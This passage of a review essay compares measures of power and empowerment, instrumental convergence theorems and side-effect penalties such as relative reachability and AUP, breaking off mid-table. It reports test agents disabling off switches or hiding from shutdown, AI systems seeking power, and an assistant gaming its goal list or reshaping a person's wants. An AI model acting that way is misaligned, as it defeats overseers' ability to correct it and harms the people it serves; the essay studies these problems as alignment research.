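A more serious difficulty is that POWER depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. Suppose a traveller at a station can take a train to any of three towns and must then stay there, while a traveller in a village can never leave. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the station has a POWER of 3/4 and the village 1/2. If the only reward is 1 for being in the village, the village has a POWER of 1 and the station 0. Turner and colleagues themselves observe that a dead end can have the highest possible POWER under a suitable distribution.

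Less extreme distributions also change POWER. If the three towns are so alike that they always have the same reward, choosing between them is worthless, and the station's POWER falls to 1/2, the same as the village's. POWER handles the red bus and the blue bus this way, but only if the researcher knows which places are alike.

The distribution also affects how much extra options are worth: having many is worth more to an agent whose goals are hard to satisfy. Suppose each room behind the doors has a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise none. POWER is then 1 − 0.99ᵏ for k rooms, or about 0.01 for one room, 0.03 for three and 0.15 for 16. The corridor that leads to one door or 16 now has an average POWER of 0.08, so an agent that seeks POWER would take the gamble it refused before.

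Turner and colleagues respond by considering every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If a single reward of 1 could be in any of the three towns or in the village, the station does better in three cases and the village in one. They use such comparisons to prove their theorems on instrumental convergence. The method counts each reassignment equally, though they concede that some may be more likely than others in practice. For example, a person who was born in the village and whose family lives there is not equally likely to prefer each of the four places.

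### What a limited agent could attain

POWER assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. The burglar who can physically dial any combination on a safe raises the same problem for empowerment.

They illustrate it with a choice between two halls, each with an astronomical number of doors. In the left hall, half of the doors lead to one room and half to another. The right hall leads to three other rooms, with one door to the first, one to the second, and all the rest to the third. An optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the left hall, where it can reach two rooms, and 3/4 in the right, where it can reach three. An agent that must learn by trying doors will soon find both rooms on the left but almost certainly only the third room on the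 right, so its POWER is 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. To reflect this, Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually use.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build people's actual behaviour into their measure of power from the start. They want AI systems to preserve people's power, so they need to know what a real person could achieve given that person's habits and mistakes. They take inspiration from Sen's capability approach, which judges people's welfare by what they are able to do and be.

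A *goal* in their measure is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as all the states in which the light is on. For each candidate goal g, a model describes how the person would behave if they pursued it. The person's capability C for that goal, starting in state s, follows three rules:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s.
- C(s, g) = 0 if it does not hold and nothing more can happen.
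- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)], where s′ is the next state and E averages over what may happen.

The result is the probability that the person reaches the goal, discounted for delay. Suppose someone wants the light on and has the faulty switch, which fails 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.95 and one attempt, their capability is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. If they can see that the light has stayed off and try once more, it rises to 0.936. The chance that the first attempt fails and the second works is 0.09, but this adds only about 0.081 because it is discounted over two steps.

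The model of behaviour greatly affects the score. The switch that always works in reverse has the same channel capacity whoever uses it, but someone who keeps trusting its label attains neither goal. Heitzig and Potham's measure therefore scores that person far below someone who knows about the reversal. This seems right for a measure of what people can achieve, but it makes the score's accuracy depend on the model of the person.

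### From many goals to one number

Heitzig and Potham combine the capabilities for all candidate goals into what they call individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over the candidate goals, and ζ (zeta) is an exponent greater than 1. If the person can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay, but none of the others, their individual power is log₂ k bits. Most of the formula follows from axioms in four steps.

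1. The names of the goals don't matter, a higher capability for any goal always increases power, and a goal with equal capability in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together with a requirement of continuity, these conditions mean that power depends on a sum, with one term for each goal.
2. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Each term must therefore grow faster and faster as capability rises.
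3. Discounting all capabilities by the same factor never changes which of two states ranks higher. This leaves only a power of C, and by the previous condition the exponent must be above 1.
4. The power from two unconnected situations adds up. Someone who can choose any of four dinners and any of eight films has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, which is 2 bits for the dinner plus 3 for the film. Only a logarithm turns products into sums in this way.

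The first step resembles Pattanaik and Xu's argument and has a similar weakness. If names don't matter, a goal nobody would want counts as much as one many people cherish, so Sen's three gruesome options still score the same as three superb ones. Heitzig and Potham accept this for the sake of generality. An alternative would be a list of fundamental capabilities that deserve protection, but they point out that such a list is hard to compile and that an AI would need to understand it deeply.

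The rules for a single capability are less well supported. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require, for example, that a capability is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. But the axioms don't determine how to average over uncertain next states, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest formula that fits.

### What the exponent does

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains the exponent with coins. One person chooses between two certain outcomes. Another chooses which of two coins to flip, and the four faces lead to four different outcomes, so this person can attain each of four goals with probability ½. With an exponent of 1, the sums 1 + 1 and 4 × ½ both equal 2, so both people have log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. With an exponent of 2, the first person still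 has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit for both, because the outcome always reveals which coin the second person chose.

The choice of exponent can change which of two lives offers more power. Suppose a school-leaver would have an even chance of entering any of ten careers in one city, and could certainly enter any of three in another. With an exponent of 1, the first city offers more power (2.32 bits against 1.58). With an exponent of 2, the second does (1.58 bits against 1.32). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a small exponent as favouring breadth and a large one as favouring peak capability.

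The axioms require only that the exponent is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2 mainly for reasons of symmetry. Full control over k outcomes gives log₂ k bits. If a single outcome is bound to happen whatever the person does, the score is zero. If pure chance picks one of the k outcomes, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which with an exponent of 2 is exactly as far below zero as full control is above it. (Scores can fall below zero only if no candidate goal holds at the start. Heitzig and Potham's full definition rules this out, by requiring that every state satisfies at least one candidate goal.)

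The symmetry is a weak reason to prefer an exponent of 2 to 1.5 or 3, which might lead to different advice for the school-leaver. It also highlights an odd consequence of rewarding reliability. A person who will certainly be sent to Paris has more individual power (0 bits) than one who will be sent to Paris or Rome on a coin toss (−1 bit), although neither has any say in the matter. The case for the exponent is much stronger where people have a choice, as in the earlier example with the coins.

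The length of a menu is one such case. Suppose a person picks the option they want 20 times as often as any particular wrong one. They succeed 83% of the time with five options, 53% with 19, and 17% with 100. At an exponent of 2, individual power is 1.80 bits with five options, peaks at 2.40 bits with 19, and falls to 1.50 bits with 100. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where e^β is how many times likelier the right option is than each wrong one and ζ is the exponent. Empowerment keeps rising with the number of options, as does individual power with an exponent of 1. An assistant that used Heitzig and Potham's measure would therefore offer a person a limited number of options.

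### Why the real goal isn't needed

Every capability in the sum is hypothetical, so nobody has to know which goal the person actually has. Heitzig and Potham avoid that question because people's goals change, the same behaviour can be consistent with different goals, and any prediction of what someone wants is uncertain. An assistant that guesses wrongly may remove the option the person was about to use.

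Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise stress that individual power involves no beliefs about which goal is the real one. This is less of an advantage over POWER, which needs a distribution of reward functions, than it may seem. Individual power gives every goal on the list equal weight, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that one can also derive it by assuming all the goals are equally likely, so whoever writes the list in effect chooses the probabilities. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle course, in which an assistant starts with equal weights and gradually adjusts them as it learns what the person wants.

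### The choice of goals

Suppose one flat is near a library with books on 16 subjects, and another is near a sports centre that offers three sports. Someone who lists the goals as "read a book", "play tennis", "swim" and "climb" gives the first flat 0 bits and the second 1.58. Someone who lists the 16 subjects separately, and sport as a single goal, gives the first flat 4 bits and the second 0. The ranking reverses even though the flats and the tenant are the same. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list may divide some goals into many more variations than others.

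Very broad goals cause a different distortion. If a person has two attainable goals in one state and four in another, the difference is 1 bit. Adding ten goals that hold in almost any circumstances, such as "the Sun still shines", raises the sums to 12 and 14 and shrinks the difference to 0.22 bits. The ranking of the two states doesn't change, but the size of the difference matters when an assistant has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

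The 2025 version deals with overlaps by requiring every possible course of events to satisfy exactly one goal. This excludes goals that are almost always true, but a designer can still divide "read a book" into 16 parts. The 2026 version considers removing the designer's discretion by treating each possible state of the world as a goal. The list of goals then depends on how finely the model describes the world, which is why Heitzig and Potham had earlier considered single states too specific. A model that records the position of every book on a shelf has many more states, and so many more goals, than one that records only whether the shelf is tidy.

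This remedy also removes much of what the rival view was supposed to add. If every final state is a goal and the person can reach k of them for certain, individual power is log₂ k, the same as empowerment. The measures still differ when results are unreliable or the person makes mistakes, but states that nobody cares about count as much as any other. To leave them out, somebody has to decide what people might plausibly want. Heitzig and Potham suggest using what language models have learned from text about human goals in general, which requires no data about any particular person. This seems the most promising source for a list of goals, although it would miss those that people seldom write about.

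The choice of goals needs particular care when an AI both uses the measure and can influence the list. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate sets of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximising individual power can game the choice. For example, an assistant could raise its user's score without giving them any new ability by replacing "the lamp is on" with a separate goal for each minute of the evening.

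## Human values as empowerment plus deviations

Heitzig and Potham's measure needs a list of goals, and POWER needs a distribution of reward functions. Jacob Cannell argues that the choice of goals or reward functions barely matters for long-term purposes, because nearly all goals call for the same early steps, such as staying alive, learning how things work and gaining resources and allies. Cannell also describes human values as mostly empowerment, with a short list of deviations.

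### Planning for reproduction

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* starts with the long delay between birth and reproduction. The brain's fastest synchronized rhythms run at about 100 cycles a second, so a person who has a child at 32 has it after roughly 100 billion cycles. Cannell thinks it implausible that a brain running on 20 watts could choose its actions by simulating their effects on reproduction that far ahead. But a young animal that stays alive and becomes healthy, skilled and well connected will probably be well placed to reproduce later. Cannell concludes that evolution produced brains that mostly pursue approximations of empowerment in the meantime.

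Several familiar motives follow from the drive for empowerment. An infant has to learn to predict the world before it can control it, so it has to be curious first. Much of what a person can bring about depends on other people, which makes status valuable. Cannell also attributes the appeal of video games to the unusually strong feeling of gaining control that they provide.

Sexual attraction has to be an exception, because animals that wanted only to keep their options open would never mate. Cannell thinks the exceptions, which include love and altruism, are the least stable human values. For example, people whose minds ran on computers would no longer need sex to reproduce. A machine built around today's version of these values might therefore preserve something that people would later have dropped, while empowerment would stay useful whatever they came to want.

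The delay before reproduction is a good reason to expect some substitute goal, but it doesn't show whether the substitute is one general drive or many specific ones.

### One general drive or many specific ones

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human drives, accepts that a clear-thinking person who set out to empower herself would do much of what people do anyway, such as make friends, save money and keep up with gossip. But infants can't work out which actions will give them more options in twenty years, so Byrnes thinks people instead have many separate innate drives that together approximate a desire for empowerment. For example, a fear of heights stops people from falling off cliffs, and a quick temper may protect someone by giving them a reputation, even if they never realise it. People learn other motives,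 such as the desire for money, because money gets them things they already like.

Cannell replies that infants don't need to calculate anything so distant. They try to control whatever hidden factors affect what happens to them, at first the positions of their own limbs and later the beliefs of their parents. The same learning process produces both skills, so an interest in status can develop without a separate drive for it. The disagreement is partly one of degree. When Byrnes suggested that a full description of a person's innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, Cannell called this reasonable.

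If evolution gave children a liking for fun because fun tended to be useful, then children want fun for its own sake, even when it no longer empowers them. In the comments on Cannell's essay, Byrnes argues that people value both fun and avoiding suffering in this way, and Cannell mostly accepts that evolution installed approximations to empowerment. This weakens the inference from why human values evolved to what those values are. As Byrnes points out, one could equally call the fear of heights an approximation to reproductive success, and few people would conclude that humans want as many descendants as possible.

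### What the convergence theorems prove

Cannell's other argument, which does not depend on evolution, is that as an agent's discount factor approaches 1, the best plan for almost any reasonable goal becomes the same as the plan that maximises empowerment. In support, Cannell cites theorems on instrumental convergence, most of which build on the work of Turner and colleagues.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

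| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Staying alive is best in four cases out of six. The proof starts with any row in which the ghost has the highest reward. Swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's gives a row in which going right is best, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. The rows produced this way are all different, so at least twice as many rows favour going right as going left.

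Turner and colleagues' original theorems guarantee only that the larger side is best, or ties for best, in at least half of the reassignments. Turner and Tadepalli strengthen this result by showing that if there are n separate swaps of this kind, at least n times as many reassignments favour the larger side as favour the smaller. With three outcomes on one side and one on the other, the larger side is favoured in at least three quarters of reassignments.

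The theorems require a symmetry in which the larger side contains a copy of the smaller one, so that after some relabelling of states, every course of events on the smaller side has an exact counterpart on the larger, with the same timing. If this holds and the two sides stay separate after the first choice, the result applies at every discount factor, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetries are hard to satisfy. A second theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Delays don't matter to these agents, so it is enough to compare the places where they could end up. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one state that it can never leave, including being switched off, as long as there are other states in which it could stay.

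Even so, the action that leads to more POWER is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal. They call this a detour. Similarly, a student who wants to be a nurse gains little from a longer course that would also qualify them as an accountant.

A larger gap between the theorems and Cannell's claim is that plans for different goals can start the same way but end differently, so the theorems do not show that the plans become the same. The agent that chose between doors eventually goes to its favourite room, however patient it is, and gives up all its other options. An agent that maximised empowerment would stay outside the rooms for as long as it could.

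### From reward functions to agents and people

The original theorems concern optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal.

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition they call retargetability. Roughly, whenever an agent chooses the smaller set of outcomes, some change to its settings, such as a swap of rewards, must make it choose the larger set. An agent that goes left whatever the rewards fails this condition, while one that picks at random among the three Pac-Man endings satisfies it and survives two times in three. An agent with no interest in options can therefore favor the larger set only because it contains more outcomes.

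Turner and Tadepalli's longer example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so changing its rewards could not have made it seek treasure in other rooms. Changing the rewards can redirect an algorithm that explores more of the temple. They expect better training methods to produce agents that are easier to redirect, and so more inclined to seek power. They also suggest, as speculation, that different rewards in training would give capable agents different internal goals.

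People can also reject something that would help with most of their goals because it conflicts with another. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Thorstad is objecting to arguments that AI systems will seize power, but the distinction applies just as well to Cannell's account, since options could be useful to nearly everyone without being most of what anyone wants.

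### Enjoying now and keeping options

In response to such objections, Cannell says that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, and that a model learned from people should supply the short-term part. This suggests a simple formula for the value of a choice:

Value = pleasure now + γ/(1 − γ) · (average reward per later step)

As in the formula for POWER, γ/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all the later steps.

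Suppose someone can spend their savings on a holiday that gives them a pleasure worth 1, but will then have to take the only job open to them. If they skip the holiday, they can afford to train for any of three jobs, including that one. The jobs' rewards per step are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the person will learn each job's reward before choosing. The single job is worth 1/2 per step on average, and the best of the three is worth 3/4 on average.

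| Discount factor | Take the holiday | Skip it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.17 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 5.50 | 6.75 |
| 0.99 | 50.50 | 74.25 |

Skipping the holiday gains 1/4 at each later step, so those steps need a total weight of more than 4 to make up for the lost pleasure, which requires a discount factor above 0.8. If the holiday were worth 2, the discount factor would have to be above 0.89. An agent that maximised empowerment would skip the holiday regardless, because it would compare 0 bits with 1.58 bits and give the pleasure no weight.

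The extra jobs are valuable only because the person doesn't yet know which one they will prefer. If they already know they want the remaining job, they will end up in it either way, so taking the holiday is better by exactly 1 at every discount factor, including 0.99.

Partial knowledge has a similar effect. With no information, the remaining job has a one-in-three chance of being the best. If the person is 90% sure that it is, they lose only 0.0375 per step on average by giving up the other two, and skipping the holiday is better only if their discount factor is above 0.96.

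People may therefore give up options because they are impatient or because they know what they want. Someone who sees only that a person took the holiday can't tell why. The difference matters for judging Cannell's replies, because many of them treat deviations from empowerment as a form of impatience.

### Gathering resources and never spending them

Cannell wants AI systems to maximise human empowerment. In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner objects that a system whose only goal was to make a person powerful would disregard what the person wanted the power for. It would even have a reason to stop them from using it, because using power often leaves a person with less of it.

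Cannell agrees that concern for the long term favours saving, but thinks that much apparent spending exchanges one kind of empowerment for another. Money spent on an evening with friends strengthens friendships, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. An expensive meal eaten alone is an exception. For such cases, Cannell suggests giving the AI system a discount factor that matches the person's own and a model of their short-term wishes.

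A matching discount factor helps with impatience but not with commitment. Another commenter gives the example of environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree in protest. This leaves them few options, but they have already decided what they want to do, like the person who knows which job they prefer. The most extreme case in the comments is someone who decides to die after a very long life. Cannell answers that a well-designed system would prevent suicide, because most people who want to die would rather have their suffering removed. A reader replies that euthanasia is legal in several countries and can be the right choice.

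Byrnes raises a related problem about timing. A system that always maximises people's future options will never favour using those options now. Cannell proposes setting a date, so that the system could, for example, maximise people's empowerment in 2048 and ignore how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would solve the problem. The fix is sensible, but somebody has to choose the date, and empowerment doesn't determine what it should be. If the date is too early, the system will neglect the long term, and if it is too late, people will wait longer than they would like.

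### The values that deviate

Byrnes's main objection is that power is only a means, and that the future would be good because of the things people would use it for, such as friendship, beauty and fun. Cannell expects the values furthest from empowerment to change the most. Byrnes replies that these values also determine what the future will be like, so people have good reason to care how they change.

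A result reported in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) supports Byrnes here. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that, if one assumes little about how agents came to have their goals, agents with different goals converge on only a few aims. These include keeping options open and keeping one's current goals. A person who values friendship therefore has as general a reason to go on valuing it as to want more options.

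Cannell is more hopeful about a future shaped by empowerment, because evolution selected only for reproductive success and still produced the whole variety of human life. Selection for empowerment might produce a varied society too. Byrnes answers with Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy for a goal tends to stop tracking the goal when somebody optimises hard for it. Friendship is useful today partly because it helps people cooperate. If a system of automated contracts did this better, an AI that maximised human empowerment would have a reason to set up the contracts and remove people's feelings of friendship.

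To prevent this, Cannell would include a direct model of fun, beauty and friendship, limit how far the AI may change people, and adjust the discount factor. These precautions are reasonable, but the first is a model of human values, which empowerment was supposed to make largely unnecessary. Cannell expects this model to be fairly easy to build because it has to cover only the short term, but that doesn't fit Cannell's own list of deviations. A short-term model accounts for the expensive meal but not for love or altruism. A parent who spends ten years caring for a sick child, for example, gives up many options for reasons other than impatience.

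### Changing what a person wants

Byrnes also asks, in a comment on Cannell's essay, how empowerment would distinguish two ways of helping someone. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to the person on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday on. Both leave the person with more options, but only the first is good for them. Steiner compares values that change in this way to rivers that start in different places. If they all run into the same ocean, nothing remains to show where each began.

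Cannell replies in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI more capable than people would do better to gather the resources itself. It would also have to preserve the person's identity, since otherwise it would be empowering somebody else. Cannell also argues that it would have no reason to change anyone's long-term goals, though it might have reason to change their discount factor.

That last concession is more serious than Cannell suggests. In the holiday example, a person with a discount factor of 0.7 takes the holiday and has 0 bits of empowerment afterwards. If an AI raised their discount factor to 0.85, they would skip the holiday and have 1.58 bits. The formula for empowerment contains no goals, but what people want affects what they do, which affects how many options they have afterwards. If the person already knew which job they wanted, greater patience would make no difference,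 so the AI would have to make them less sure or make them value options for their own sake.

The requirement to preserve identity limits such changes, but an AI would still have a reason to make them. Steiner expects an AI to treat the requirement as a constraint and to change the person as far as it allows. Cannell accepts that optimising only for empowerment might eventually "strip away some of our human values", though not most of them. The protection therefore depends on how identity is defined, and whoever defines it has to decide which values a person could lose and still be the same person.

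## Lost options as a measure of side effects

Anyone who asks an AI to maximise people's empowerment has to decide which of their values it may change. Research on side effects uses the measure more narrowly. The agent has its own task, and its ability to pursue many goals serves only as the reference level for a penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this baseline measures impact and is not a standard of good performance, since a robot that never moves has no impact but is not useful.

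*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot whose designers may get the reward function wrong at first and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the robot has already broken an expensive machine. Because the machine had many uses, breaking it sets back many goals, probably including the one the designers intended. Protecting the ability to pursue many arbitrary goals may therefore protect the intended one, even if nobody has written it down.

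### Two penalties

Krakovna and colleagues call their measure *relative reachability*. In a predictable world, the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the fastest route and γ is a discount factor. It is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the present state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

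The sum runs over all N states y, and the maximum with zero makes only losses count. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β · d, where the designer chooses the weight β.

Earlier methods penalised an agent only for losing the ability to return to its starting state, so breaking one vase carried the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box permanently into a corner. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways and can still move it afterwards, but can't restore the exact starting position because it ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the older penalty took the shortest route and scored 0, while agents with relative reachability scored close to 1, the score for the best behaviour.

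*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, is Turner and colleagues' alternative. It replaces the states with a set of spare goals, which are reward functions other than the agent's task:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for spare goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The designer divides the penalty by the sum of the values after inaction, so that the units don't matter, and multiplies it by a weight λ.

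Suppose a household robot has three spare goals: sweeping the floor, wheeling in a tea trolley and climbing the stairs. It considers moving the trolley's motor to its own legs.

| Spare goal | Value after inaction | Value after the action | Absolute change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the floor | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel in the trolley | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Climb the stairs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
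| Total | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the motor helps with a task worth 0.6, and the designer subtracts these totals directly, a robot that pays only for losses comes out 0.2 ahead and takes the motor. A robot that pays for any change would end up at −0.2, so it leaves the trolley alone. (Dividing by the total after inaction, as Turner and colleagues do, would turn the 0.8 into 0.42.)

The values add up to 1.9 either way, so a penalty on the robot's average ability, which is roughly what POWER measures, would be zero. A penalty on lost empowerment has the same fault. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks. The agent has lost some reachable states and gained others, so its empowerment may not change. Both penalties above avoid this because they compare the options one by one before adding up the differences.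 Turner and colleagues also reject an earlier suggestion to limit the agent's empowerment itself, because the result depends on how the designer encodes the actions.

### Counting gains as well as losses

A robot penalized only for losses can acquire anything without penalty, provided it gives nothing up. Suppose it copies the building's master key, and its values for the three goals all rise to 0.9. The loss is zero, but the absolute change is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8, the same as for taking the motor. Keys, money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that acquires them changes its prospects for many spare goals. Penalizing absolute change therefore discourages an agent from accumulating power, even though the formula has no term for power.

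Turner and colleagues were mainly concerned with people's ability to correct the robot. If people are about to switch it off, doing nothing leaves it with a value of zero for every spare goal. Hiding would keep those values at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which is a total absolute change of 1.9 but involves no loss, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in a test world with an off switch. When they compared the agent's options with those it would have had if it had never acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone.

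Penalizing gains in options as well as losses has a drawback, because many gains are welcome. A robot that repairs a broken lift would be penalized for being able to reach more floors afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues warn that this absolute version of the penalty can hinder useful changes more than the version that counts only losses. Counting losses is probably enough for a vacuum cleaner, which has little power to gain. The case for counting gains is much stronger for an agent with access to money and computer networks.

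### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works well if only the agent changes the world, but otherwise it gives the agent an incentive to prevent other changes. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. With this baseline, agents with either penalty took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8.

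A second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes trouble when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so after the rescue the agent incurs a penalty at every step for the difference, which it can end by putting the vase back on the belt. Most versions of the penalty produced this behaviour. The exceptions included relative reachability without discounting, which gives no penalty for an action the agent can reverse.

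The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at this one step. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase. At the next step, both sides of the comparison start with the vase safe, so putting it back does not reduce the penalty.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it reaches the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Turner and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent has two steps to disable an off switch before it is shut down. Suppose its only spare goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), and waiting is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The difference is 1. With their discount factor of 0.996,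 comparing with an actual shutdown would have given a difference of 250.

Both groups deal with this by simulating several more steps in which the agent does nothing, once after the action and once without it. The dropped vase breaks in only one of the two simulations. Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five small grid worlds, mostly with 30 randomly generated spare goals. An agent failed if it pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person, disabled its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocked a pallet on its way to a person.

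| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability (never-acted baseline) | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP with stepwise baseline and simulation | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| The same without simulation | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
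| AUP with never-acted baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. AUP's success therefore supports those two choices more than its use of auxiliary goals.

### Future tasks and the open door

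The stepwise baseline has a weakness that these tests didn't cover. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to the shop. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. With simulation, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. At the next step, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes a broken vase and the agent has no reason to close the door. If we instead compare with a world in which the agent never acted, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

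Krakovna and colleagues first used the never-acted baseline for relative reachability, then adopted the stepwise one from Turner and colleagues, and in 2020 went back to recommending the never-acted one. An agent undoes its own action both when it puts the rescued vase back on the belt and when it closes the door, but only the first defeats the purpose of the task. No choice of baseline can separate the two cases, because they differ in what the designer wanted. The 2020 paper suggests using the task reward to make this distinction, for example by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of once for picking it up. This seems reasonable, since the designer has to describe the task anyway.

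Their method also gives a reason for caring about lost options, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent receives extra reward for its ability to complete possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some state:

Extra reward = β · D · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ

F(i) is the probability of task i, and Vᵢ is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to complete the task. D is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise. On its own, this reward has the same fault as maximising empowerment, because an agent takes the sushi off the belt in case it needs it for a future task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore replace n with the larger of n and n′, where n′ is the number of steps the agent would have needed if it had never acted.

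Suppose an agent would be 5 steps from some goal if it did nothing. With γ at 0.9, doing nothing earns it 0.59 for that goal. If its actions bring it within 3 steps, it still earns 0.59, but if they put it 8 steps away, it earns only 0.43. Because the reward falls when the agent moves further from a goal but doesn't rise when it gets closer, the incentives in a predictable world are the same as with relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a world no behaviour earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to interfere, but it also isn't penalised for gaining power.

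The proof doesn't extend to chance events. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should let that happen and still avoid breaking the vase the other nine times. To do both, it would have to know which case it was in, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to give it that knowledge outside a simulation.

In the experiments, exact versions of the method avoided every side effect that could be tested. A version that estimated the future-task values with a neural network did less well. Adding the baseline cut its interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 instances per episode, but it still caused 0.12 side effects per episode with a single vase and 1.04 in a puzzle with three boxes.

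### SafeLife

These test worlds have at most a few dozen states or a handful of objects. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, a game called SafeLife. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent can wreck a pattern just by walking past it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large.

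Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single spare goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the spare reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how its actions affected the spare reward, and another 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty. The task rewarded it for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns did not affect the reward, and the side-effect score measured how much the agent had disturbed them.

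| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
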